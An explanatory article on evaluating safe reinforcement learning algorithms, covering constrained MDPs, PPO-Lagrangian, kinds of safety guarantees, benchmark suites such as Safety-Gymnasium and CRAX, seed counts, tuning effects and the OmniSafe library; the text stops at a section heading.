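# Checking new safe reinforcement learning algorithms: transparency, interpretability, verification and validation

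## What it means to check a safe reinforcement learning algorithm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the score. The program will make mistakes as it learns, and if the score leaves out some kind of damage, training does not discourage it. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) covers methods for raising the score while limiting or ruling out unsafe behaviour during learning, in later use, or both.

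The field grew from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years, according to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021). *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) finds four meanings of "safe" in use: performing consistently under varied conditions, keeping within stated constraints, having the right objective, and letting a human intervene. Anyone checking a new algorithm therefore has to establish what its designers are claiming before asking whether the claim is true.

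### A robot, a goal and some hazards

A small example comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. A robot in a flat arena must reach a goal area and should stay out of hazard zones, which are marked by circles on the floor. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes a version in which the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. The simulator also rearranges the layout at the start of every attempt, so the robot cannot succeed by memorising one route.

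The *state* consists of the positions of the robot, goal and hazards, and the robot's speed, at one moment. The robot receives only sensor readings of the state, including those from a simulated lidar that detects nearby objects. An *action* is a pair of numbers between −1 and +1, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from what the robot observes. After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, which in this task includes a bonus for moving towards the goal and another for reaching it. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which here lasts 1,000 steps. Training means running many episodes and adjusting the network to increase the total reward.

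So far nothing keeps the robot out of the hazards. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every step inside a hazard. Somebody then has to choose the size of the penalty, and Ray and colleagues point out that no calculation done before training turns a desired level of safety into the right number. The results can be very sensitive to this choice. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe region. It spent far too long outside the region when the fixed penalty was 1, and never learned to collect any reward when the penalty was 5.

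The standard alternative keeps the two things apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a model of a sequential task with a reward to maximise and a separate *cost* whose expected total must stay within a limit. For the robot, the cost is 1 for each step in a hazard and 0 otherwise. Write R for the total reward of an episode, C for its total cost, and E for the average over all the randomness in layouts and actions. The problem is then to find the policy that will

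maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The designer chooses d, the cost limit. Ray and colleagues used d = 25, which over 1,000 steps lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in hazard zones. Some versions of the formula also discount future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

### PPO-Lagrangian and its multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian is a standard algorithm for this problem, and newer ones routinely use it as the yardstick. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small, cautious steps, and adds a penalty whose size adjusts itself during training. The penalty's weight is a number λ ≥ 0, the *multiplier*. Instead of the constrained problem, the algorithm works on the combined quantity

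E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d),

pushing the policy to make it larger while moving λ in the direction that makes it smaller.

In each round of training, the current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the program records every reward and cost. It averages the total cost per episode and uses that average to update λ. PPO then shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, as measured by reward minus λ times cost. The expected values come from two other networks, one predicting future reward and the other future cost, which the program also retrains each round.

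The rule for the multiplier is short:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − d)).

For example, the limit d might be 25, the step size 0.01 and the current multiplier λ 0.5. If the robot averages 45 steps in hazards per episode, it is 20 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, to 0.7. Each step in a hazard then counts as a loss of 0.7 units of reward. If the robot averages 15 steps instead, it is 10 under the limit, and λ falls by 0.1, to 0.4. λ stops changing when the average is exactly 25. The method therefore pushes the average towards the limit rather than towards zero, so where shortcuts through hazards increase reward, a successful run tends to end with a robot that spends about 25 steps per episode in hazards.

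It also reacts late, because the average cost has to exceed the limit before the penalty grows. Achiam and colleagues note that this kind of update only guarantees that the policy satisfies the constraint at convergence, and in their experiments the cost often overshot or undershot the limit during training. The four-legged robot's training looked fine until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier could not adjust fast enough. Researchers are still working on damping these swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback system and uses a controller from engineering to adjust the multiplier. When a robot learns in the real world near people, its cost throughout training matters, not only its final cost.

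### On average, with a stated probability, always

A limit on expected cost is the weakest of three kinds of safety claim in common use. For the robot they look like this:

- On average: E[C] ≤ d.
- With a stated probability: P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the accepted chance of failure.
- Always: cₜ = 0 at every step t of every episode, where cₜ is the cost of that step.

A limit on average cost only loosely limits the probability of a high-cost episode. Suppose the robot stays clear of hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps in them in the tenth. Its average cost is 25, so it still satisfies the CMDP. By Markov's inequality, when costs cannot be negative, at most a fraction 1/k of episodes can have a cost of k times the average or more. An average of 25 therefore allows up to a quarter of all episodes to have a cost of 100 or more.

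Trained policies can fail to meet even the weakest kind of claim, that the average cost stays within the limit d. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian with d = 25 on the hardest of three settings in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and ran the ten resulting policies for 500 episodes. The cost exceeded 25 in 39.2% of the episodes and 100 in 31.6%. The second figure alone puts the average cost on these test runs above 31.

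An algorithm can aim at a probability directly, but this can greatly reduce its reward. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained several algorithms to keep the chance of exceeding a cost of 100 below 2% on their own rebuild of the goal-and-hazards task. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, settled at 6% when given this target, and none of its 30 training runs met it. Tangri and Calliess's own method, which bounds the risk conservatively from the mean and variance of the cost, settled at 1.1%, and 87% of its runs met the target. Its average reward was 4.0, against 12.1 for CPO and 69.0 for ordinary PPO with no constraint. They also found that assuming costs follow a bell curve, a common shortcut, gave a risk estimate about 30,000 times too low for this task.

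A safety probability must also specify the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level for each time step, while the formula above concerns a whole episode. If a robot avoids hazards with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step episode without a violation. One way to bound the risk over a whole episode is to use a certificate, a function over states whose checkable properties imply that the bound holds.

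Where a single failure is intolerable, a safety constraint must always hold. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) gives collisions in autonomous driving and voltage limits in power systems as examples, and notes that such hard constraints require accurate models of the system and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. It recommends training with soft penalties and then adding a hard filter to the finished system. Most safe RL research uses soft constraints, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Even a hard guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. According to Brunke and colleagues, a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. For example, if the model assumes that the robot stops within ten centimetres, the guarantee does not apply when a wet floor makes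 it slide further.

### Transparency, interpretability, verification, validation

People who check algorithms look for several different properties, whose names are easy to confuse. An algorithm can have any one of them and lack another.

*Transparency* is disclosure of an algorithm's design, code, settings, data and test results in enough detail for others to examine and repeat the work. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand why a policy acts as it does and predict what it will do. Suppose the robot's developers publish everything, including the network's weights. Ray and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, which have 65,536 connections between those two layers alone. Anyone could rerun the robot, but the weights would not show them why it passes one hazard on the left and clips the next. Conversely, a developer might release a policy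 of ten readable rules without disclosing that it was the best scorer of fifty they trained. Outsiders could understand the rules but could not tell how much of the score was luck. Readable rules can also be unsafe, since one of them may send the robot across a hazard when the goal is near.

*Verification* means checking, by proof where possible, that an algorithm, program or policy meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. *Validation* means checking that the specification and the resulting behaviour are right for the intended use. A verified system can still fail validation. In the robot task's easier version with hazards, the arena also holds one vase, a fragile object, and the cost function does not count hitting it. A robot proven never to enter a hazard zone could still smash the vase in every episode. This is harmless in a benchmark whose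 designers left the vase out of the cost function deliberately, but if a warehouse team forgot to include glass doors in its specification, a robot proven to meet that specification could still drive into them.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) records a different definition of safety, under which an agent is safe if it can return to any state it has visited. By that standard a robot may drive through a painted circle and out again but may not break anything, so the broken vase would have counted as a safety failure. Ray and colleagues reject the definition as a general rule because it also forbids good actions that happen to be irreversible. They take more seriously the objection that constraints only move the difficulty, because a designer who can write the wrong reward can also write the wrong cost. They answer that a program can learn the cost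 function from examples or preferences that people supply, and that a learned rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from task to task better than a learned reward. This reply is reasonable, but someone still has to validate the learned cost function.

A policy can also satisfy a specification without doing anything useful, so measuring cost alone can be misleading. For example, a robot that never moves from a safe starting spot has zero cost. Tetteh and Fleming found a milder form of this problem. Their modified algorithm reduced the share of very costly episodes on the hard driving setting from 31.6% to 19.4%, but 28.6% of its episodes combined zero cost with almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for plain PPO-Lagrangian. Some of the improvement may have come from cars driving less. On a separate racing task, none of their policies completed the route, and lower cost largely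 reflected shorter distances.

Validation can succeed, within limits, without verification. A team might watch the robot for 1,000 episodes in the actual building, with the people who work there, and see nothing go wrong. That is good evidence that the team is asking for the right behaviour, but limited evidence about rare failures. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 independent trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

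### The mathematics, the code, the policy and the system

The developer of a new algorithm eventually produces four things that others can check. The first is the mathematics, which consists of an update rule and perhaps a theorem about it. The second is the code that implements the rule. The third is the trained policy, a particular network produced by running the code. The fourth is the deployed system, in which that network receives signals from real sensors and drives real motors. Evidence about one of these is often presented as if it covered the others.

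CPO shows how far apart they can be. Its theorem concerns a policy update that keeps the new policy close to the old one, within a distance δ. If the update solves its optimisation problem exactly, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × a / (1 − γ)²,

where a measures how much worse than expected, in cost, the new policy's actions can be in the worst state. This is a real guarantee about every step of training, and PPO-Lagrangian has nothing like it. Now put in some numbers. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a = 0.1, the second term is 140. But a robot that pays a cost of 1 at every single step has a total discounted cost of only 100. The theorem is true, and on these numbers it rules nothing out.

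Even where the bound is tight enough to be informative, the program people run does not meet the theorem's conditions. One reason is *function approximation*. Nobody can solve the update exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so Achiam and colleagues used linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance. They acknowledge that the program can take a bad step as a result, so they added a recovery procedure and a safety margin.

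The theorem also uses true averages, while the program estimates them from a finite batch of episodes. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, per batch for the simpler robots. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 50, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9. A robot whose true average is 34 will then quite often appear to meet a limit of 25. Tangri and Calliess, whose theorem extends CPO's, state that both sets of bounds leave out this estimation error.

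When Ray and colleagues ran CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on 18 tasks, CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all of them. On a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, CPO's average violation was 0.593 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.026. CPO has the stronger theorem but did much worse on safety, though it kept far more reward (0.784 against 0.24). The comparison has weaknesses. It used three random seeds per task and hand-tuned settings, and it left out the learned predictor of failures that Achiam and colleagues had used to build their safety margin. It therefore tested one implementation of CPO, and programs that share an algorithm's name can differ.

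The multiplier update is a smaller example. The version of PPO-Lagrangian that Tetteh and Fleming describe passes the cost gap through Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the signal. On the first update, Adam uses only the sign of the gap. Starting from 0.5 with a step size of 0.01, an average cost of 45 moves the multiplier to 0.51, rather than the 0.7 given by the textbook formula, and an average cost of 15 moves it to 0.49. Both versions would ordinarily be called PPO-Lagrangian, but a reader who had only the textbook formula would predict the wrong training curve for the version that uses Adam.

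Correct code does not guarantee a safe policy either. A training run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and different seeds give different networks. Tetteh and Fleming trained two separate sets of policies with the same effective configuration, and the share of very costly episodes differed between the sets by 7 to 8 percentage points in each driving setting. A proof that one network never enters a hazard does not show that the algorithm is safe, because the next run will produce a different network. A policy can also be entirely safe even if no theorem exists about the way it was trained.

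Deployment also introduces physical differences. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treats training and deployment as separate stages and describes what can change between them: sensors misreport the state, motors carry out an action imperfectly or fail, and physical parameters differ from the simulated ones. A robot can run the same network file that passed every test and still roll into a hazard because its lidar reading arrived a tenth of a second late. Other parts of the system can make it safer, such as an emergency stop or a shield, a component that blocks actions whose computed risk is too high. An engineer who has to approve the robot therefore needs evidence about the whole system in its actual setting. A safety case is meant to organise that evidence into a structured argument.

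## Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX: scoring algorithms against a limit on cost

The usual first check on a new safe RL algorithm is a benchmark, a fixed set of simulated tasks on which different researchers can train their algorithms and compare rewards and costs without needing a theorem or a robot. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), an early benchmark, was a set of small two-dimensional puzzles. The learning program received one score, the reward, while a second, hidden score measured whether it was reaching its goal safely. Ray and colleagues note that the designers meant only one of the puzzles to measure safe exploration, the problem of avoiding harm while still learning.

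Two years later OpenAI released Safety Gym, with 18 constrained tasks for simulated robots that move continuously. It connected to the physics simulator MuJoCo through software that lost support after 2021, so a group at Peking University rebuilt and expanded it as *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The new version added robots, tasks with cameras and tasks with several robots at once. It also fixed some faults, such as the inability of one of Safety Gym's two simulated lidars to detect low-lying objects. In June 2026 a group at Eindhoven University of Technology released *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor. The group used the resulting speed to compare algorithms and to measure how reliable such comparisons are.

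### The Goal task in detail

The newer suites include Safety Gym's robot-and-hazards task under the name Goal. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazard zones and one vase for the easier constrained version. The simulator scatters them, along with the robot and the goal, over a square 3 units wide.

The simplest robot, Point, receives 60 numbers at each step. Twelve come from motion sensors, three each from an accelerometer, a speed sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. The other 48 come from three simulated lidars, one each for the goal, hazards and vases, and each covering 16 directions. Each lidar detects only one kind of object, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, so the policy never has to work out what kind of object it is facing. By default, the lidar loops over the objects of its kind and fills in a reading for each direction instead of tracing beams, so nothing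 can hide a hazard from the robot. The task therefore tests whether an algorithm can balance reward against cost when perception is already solved.

The reward at each step is

r = β × (distance to the goal one step ago − distance now),

plus a bonus on reaching the goal, where β is a fixed scale factor. Over a whole trip the intermediate distances cancel. A robot that starts 2 units away and drives to the goal collects about 2β from the formula, whether it went straight through a hazard or around it. The detour costs it only time. But the goal moves after each success, so a robot that makes detours reaches fewer goals in an episode and earns fewer bonuses. That is why reward and cost pull against each other in this task.

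The cost is 1 for each step in a hazard zone, and the customary limit is 25 per episode. Ji and colleagues object to costs that are only 0 or 1, because a robot that nudges a vase then incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying. In CRAX's version of Goal, the cost inside a round hazard zone rises from zero at the edge to a maximum at the centre, and some hazards are solid obstacles that incur a cost on contact. CRAX also keeps the limit of 25 for every task, although episodes last 200 steps for a robot arm and 2,000 for a robot pushing a block. The allowance per step is therefore 0.125 for the arm and 0.0125 for the robot pushing a block. The limit is a convention and does not represent a fixed amount of harm, so comparing costs makes sense only within the same task and suite.

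### Three measures for a training run

Ray and colleagues proposed measuring three things:

- the average total reward per episode at the end of training;
- the average total cost per episode at the end of training;
- the cost rate, which is all the cost of the entire training run divided by the number of steps.

Their ranking rule places any policy within the cost limit above any policy over it. If two policies within the limit trained for equally long, one ranks higher if it is better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. The rule leaves some pairs unranked, for example when one policy has more reward and the other has a lower cost rate.

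The cost rate is included because a policy that ends up safe may have done a lot of damage while learning. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a rate of 0.025 means that the average cost of a training episode equalled the limit. Ray and colleagues concede that large swings can produce the same rate as steady behaviour. For example, a run that incurs a cost of 25 in every training episode has the same rate, 0.025, as one that incurs 50 per episode during the first half of training and 0 during the second.

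Tomilin and colleagues use a measure that distinguishes the two runs. It counts only the cost above the limit, averages it over training and divides by the limit. The steady run scores 0, while the other has an average excess of 12.5 and scores 0.5. But this measure can't distinguish a run with a cost of 24 in every episode from a run with no cost. Ray and colleagues had argued for counting all costs for roughly this reason, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk, whether above or below the limit. Reporting both measures would take little extra work.

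### What the CRAX comparison found

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe RL algorithms, with plain PPO for reference, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 settings. In three tasks, the Point robot must reach goals, push a block or circle inside a boundary. In two, a humanoid must move forward under a speed limit or crouch beneath a low ceiling. In the other three, a two-legged walker must place its feet between hazards, a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, and a two-joint arm must reach a target without crossing marked areas.

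Each training run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Ray and colleagues used for their simpler robots. Each combination of algorithm and setting had ten seeds, and each final policy had 128 test episodes. An algorithm counted as safe in a setting if its average cost was below 25, and the safe algorithm with the highest reward won the setting.

| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Safe (share of 24 settings) | Wins |
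|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty according to the cost | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost while keeping each update small | 83% | 6 |
| PPOPID | Adds a controller to PPO-Lagrangian to damp swings | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty step by step while the cost is too high | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 50% | 1 |
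| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost allowance to the policy's observations | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 12% | 2 |

No algorithm is best at everything. PPO-Lagrangian was the most dependable on safety, but it often earned much less reward. On the hardest version of Goal, it earned a reward of 7.0, while P3O earned 56.0 and also stayed under the cost limit.

The percentages are hard to interpret without the costs. PPO-Lagrangian failed once, with a cost of 25.3, and P3O failed seven times, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0. Plain PPO had an average cost of 1,153 on the easiest version of the humanoid speed task. All of these results count equally as "unsafe". Algorithms that steer their cost towards the limit will often land just above or below it, and which side is partly chance.

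The wins are just as fragile. PPO-Lagrangian won the easiest version of Goal with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, but only because FOCOPS, which earned 37.2, had a cost of 25.1, just over the limit of 25. P3O won the hardest version of the six-legged walking task with a reward of 0.1, because every algorithm that met the limit had more or less stopped walking. Plain PPO earned 15.6 there by putting the wrong feet down. PPO ignores cost, but its cost happened to be below 25 in three of the 24 settings, including the two it won, so the limit made no difference in those three.

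Final scores also leave out what happened during training. On the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS throughout training. P3O learned fastest on average, but it also exceeded the cost limit most on nearly every task where any of the four exceeded it. On the humanoid speed task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. All four met the limit on that task by the end of training, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout. PPOPID exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did, which is what its controller was designed to achieve.

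None of this matters much in a simulator, but it would on real hardware, because even a run that stayed exactly at the limit for 500,000 episodes would accumulate 12.5 million units of cost.

### What an average hides

A policy's average cost can meet the limit while some episodes go far over it. Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 in each of 100 test episodes, while another has a cost of 0 in 90 of them and 200 in the other 10. Both average 20 and pass a limit of 25. Over the worst tenth of episodes, however, the first policy averages 20 and the second 200. Statisticians call this average over the worst cases the conditional value at risk. Ray and colleagues mention it as another quantity that a designer could constrain, but they and the CRAX group both score algorithms by the plain average, which would give these two policies the same cost score.

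Benchmarks also average costs over seeds. An overall cost of 20 could come from ten trained robots that each have one terrible episode in ten, or from nine robots with no cost and one with a cost of 200 in every episode. These are very different situations for someone who means to deploy a single robot. A few test episodes would expose the robot that always fails, but could easily miss failures that occur in only one episode in ten. Publishing the spread of costs for each seed would show which situation applies.

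Ji and colleagues partly address this by sorting episodes into bands by cost, from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. They found that during training, PPO-Lagrangian produced more episodes at both extremes than CPO, whose costs clustered closer to the limit.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Ray and colleagues used three seeds for each task. To measure how the number of seeds affects the precision of results, Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks and computed 95% confidence intervals for the average final score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true average 95% of the time. The interval extended above and below the average by about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed the interval only slightly.

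The textbook formula explains this pattern:

half-width = t × s / √n.

Here n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation between them, and t corrects for estimating s from so few runs. For a 95% interval, t is 12.7 with two seeds, 4.3 with three, 2.8 with five and 2.1 with twenty. The first few extra seeds narrow the interval by both reducing t and increasing n. After that t barely changes, so the interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes about four times as many runs.

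An interval of 22% is still wide. If one algorithm averages 100 and another 120, their intervals are 100 ± 22 and 120 ± 26. The difference is 20, with an uncertainty of about ±34, so five seeds would not be enough to tell which is better.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was around 5% on Goal and on the circling task, but around 30% on block-pushing, six-legged walking and foot placement. On the hardest tasks, a run occasionally fails to learn anything useful, which widens the interval however many other runs succeed. Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On block-pushing and the arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

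Running a policy for 128 test episodes gives a good estimate of that policy's average cost, but only training with more seeds shows how much one policy differs from the next. A 20% improvement from three seeds on a single task of this kind is very weak evidence that an algorithm is better. The same improvement across many tasks would be more convincing.

### One ordinary setting reverses a ranking

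Running more seeds reduces the role of luck but does not make up for uneven tuning. On the easiest version of the block-pushing task, FOCOPS earned 64.3 in the main comparison and PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6. A reader could reasonably conclude that FOCOPS has a better method for handling cost when a robot has to push objects.

Tomilin and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, in shorter runs of 300 million steps. One was PPO's clip setting, ε, which has nothing to do with safety. PPO calculates the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing an action to the old policy's. Once this ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve PPO's objective, so a smaller ε makes updates more cautious. Lowering ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to 81–82, while their costs stayed between 24.9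 and 25.9. FOCOPS, which does not use ε, fell from first place to last, with a reward of 50.3 in its base configuration.

These runs used only three seeds, on one of the two tasks where three seeds had given false confidence. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because all three algorithms' rewards changed together and an intermediate value of 0.2 gave rewards between 67 and 75. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings also raised its reward to 71.2 in a separate set of 500-million-step runs.

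The base settings came from an older simulator, Brax, whose developers had tuned them for robots moving without constraints. The main results also suggest that these settings did not suit every task. Plain PPO, which ignores cost and should give a rough idea of the reward available, earned 30.0 on the middle level of Goal, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 and stayed within the cost limit.

Costs were much less sensitive to the algorithms' settings than rewards were. PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit under most settings, so a benchmark is more reliable for checking whether these algorithms meet the limit than for ranking them by reward. If a developer spends weeks tuning a new algorithm but runs PPO-Lagrangian with its default settings, the new algorithm may win only because it was tuned. Developers should say which library's version of the baseline they used, because implementations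 of the same algorithm can differ.

### Why a faster simulator makes for better evidence

All these extra runs take computing time. Tomilin and colleagues compared the speed of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on one machine, using three tasks that both include. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when simulating a few robots at once, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 parallel simulations. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with the humanoid and around a million on the other two tasks, which is between 25 and 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. They estimate that the full set of experiments takes two weeks on a single graphics processor with CRAX and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

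A group that needs a year for one comparison will probably settle for three seeds and default settings. If the comparison took two weeks, the group could use ten seeds, vary the settings and repeat any result that looks odd. Speed does not make the simulation more realistic, though, and the version of MuJoCo that CRAX uses lacks some kinds of collision available in ordinary MuJoCo.

Scores do not carry over from one suite to the other either, because CRAX's versions of Goal and block-pushing are deliberately harder. CRAX compares the suites on one closely matched task, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost near 25 in both suites, but took about 1.0 million steps to get there in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The suites differ in both physics and PPO code, so such a gap is unsurprising.

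### Camera images

All the scores above come from policies that receive sensor readings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel camera images, taken either from the robot or from outside it. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm, including unconstrained PPO, learned anything meaningful even at the easiest level. On Goal, block-pushing and circling, every algorithm earned less reward from the robot's camera than from sensor readings, and less still from the outside view. None learned to push the block from the outside view. The constrained algorithms sacrificed reward and still did not reliably stay within the cost limit.

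PPO's failures suggest that much of the difficulty is in learning to interpret images. Each policy received a single still frame, which doesn't show how fast things are moving, so a richer input might help. Even so, a good score with simulated lidar is weak evidence about a robot that has to find hazards with a camera. HASARD (2025), an earlier suite by Tomilin and others, focuses on this problem. Its tasks run in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person game Doom.

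### Factories, ordered tasks and a limit of zero

Most of these suites are about robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead presents nine tasks from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, such as switching power stations on and off, managing stock and blending materials in a refinery. Most of the tasks involve no randomness, so conventional optimisation software can compute the best reward possible without breaking any constraint. CRAX has no such reference value, so its users can see that one algorithm beats another but not how far either is from the best safe policy.

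Ramanujam and colleagues counted a task as solved if an algorithm came within 35% of the optimal reward with a cost below 25. Five of the eight cases they discuss in detail were solved by at least one of their eight algorithms. None of the algorithms solved the blending problem or two problems in scheduling chemical production. In these, a slightly different action can require a different sequence of machines and suddenly break a constraint, but the algorithms rely on improving a policy by small adjustments. In several cases, an algorithm's cost in testing differed from its cost at the end of training by more than 100 units and more than 30%, so it matters which of the two a developer reports.

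They rank algorithms differently too. First they discard any algorithm that another one beats on both reward and cost. Then they score the rest by

α × reward − (1 − α) × cost,

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and repeat this for 101 values of α from 0 to 1. The algorithm that comes first over the widest range of α counts as the best. This avoids the sharp cut between 24.9 and 25.1, but it also lets a high reward make up for broken constraints, and Ramanujam and colleagues warn that the rescaling can make large differences in cost look small.

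Other suites use a different kind of requirement. Jaxolotl states its tasks in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time and order, such as "press the button before entering the room, and never touch the vase". A running total of cost cannot express the order of events unless the state also records what has already happened.

Researchers can also make the limit stricter. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that it adapted to each. Tightening the limit by 10 lost much more reward than loosening it by 10 gained. Tests of SB-TRPO, another safe RL algorithm, use a limit of zero. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of zero is possible only if the cost is zero in practically every episode. A limit on average cost, usually the weakest kind of safety claim, therefore becomes almost the strongest. PPO-Lagrangian is poorly suited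 to a limit of zero because its penalty multiplier falls only when the average cost is below the limit. That can never happen when the limit is zero, so every violation during training raises the penalty permanently.

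## OmniSafe and VLM-Safe-RL: testing a new algorithm in a shared code library

A benchmark supplies the tasks, but each research group still has to write or borrow the code that trains an agent on them. Mistakes in this code can worsen results without causing an error message. If a group writes its own PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline for a new algorithm, such a mistake makes the new algorithm look better than it is. Shared code libraries reduce this risk, because many people run and inspect the same baseline.

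OpenAI published code for four safe RL algorithms in 2019 but did not maintain it, and the machine-learning software it depended on became obsolete. The Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium then wrote a replacement called OmniSafe. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists 33 algorithms. Some learn by acting in a simulator, some from recorded data, and some by first learning a model of the environment.

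### What OmniSafe supplies

All the algorithms run through one interface. The library divides training into parts: one runs copies of the task in parallel, another prepares the data in the form an algorithm needs, and a third updates the networks. A developer can often replace one part without changing the others. For example, OmniSafe replaces only the part that prepares the data to convert an ordinary constrained task to the form PPOSauté needs. When two algorithms share most of their code, fewer accidental differences can explain a gap between their scores.

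Ji and colleagues also wrote unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code. A unit test could confirm, for example, that the multiplier never falls below zero, but not that a policy trained with that multiplier will stay within its cost limit. They therefore trained the algorithms on Safety Gym and on velocity tasks, in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, and compared the results with those in the original papers. The library includes settings, tutorials and example code for repeating these runs.

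### PPO in three libraries

Ji and colleagues also checked their versions of seven widely used algorithms against those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The table gives PPO's return (total reward per episode) after a million training steps on six velocity tasks. The figures are averages and standard deviations over repeated tests with several seeds.

| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
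|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 ± 658 | 2,607 ± 1,416 | 1,781 ± 781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 ± 1,564 | 6,299 ± 1,692 | 5,075 ± 2,225 |
| Hopper | 2,680 ± 922 | 1,835 ± 862 | 839 ± 351 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 ± 608 | 677 ± 190 | 763 ± 170 |
| Swimmer | 113 ± 20 | 38 ± 9 | 274 ± 88 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 ± 1,547 | 3,748 ± 1,833 | 3,304 ± 706 |

OmniSafe's PPO scored highest on four of the six tasks, Tianshou's on HalfCheetah, and Stable-Baselines3's on Swimmer. The three average scores are close on Walker2d, but on Ant OmniSafe's is 2.4 times that of Stable-Baselines3. Stable-Baselines3's settings were tuned to each task, while OmniSafe's were the same for all six, so the comparison doesn't show whether the differences in score come from the code or the settings.

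The comparison does make a gross error in OmniSafe's PPO unlikely, since a badly broken program would hardly reach such returns. But nobody knows the correct return for PPO on Ant, and a mistake can raise a return as well as lower it. All seven algorithms also ignore cost, so the comparison didn't test the network that predicts future cost or the rule that updates the multiplier. On these tasks, a high return can even be a sign of unsafe behavior. In longer runs of ten million steps on Ant, OmniSafe's PPO had a return of 5,978 at an average cost of 958, because it broke the speed limit almost all the time, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3,262 at a cost of 12.

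Ji and colleagues report costs for the constrained algorithms. Some of these algorithms have an average cost of exactly 25.00 because they stop an episode when its cost passes a set value. This average could be mistaken for perfect control of the cost.

### PPO-Lagrangian on both sides of the limit

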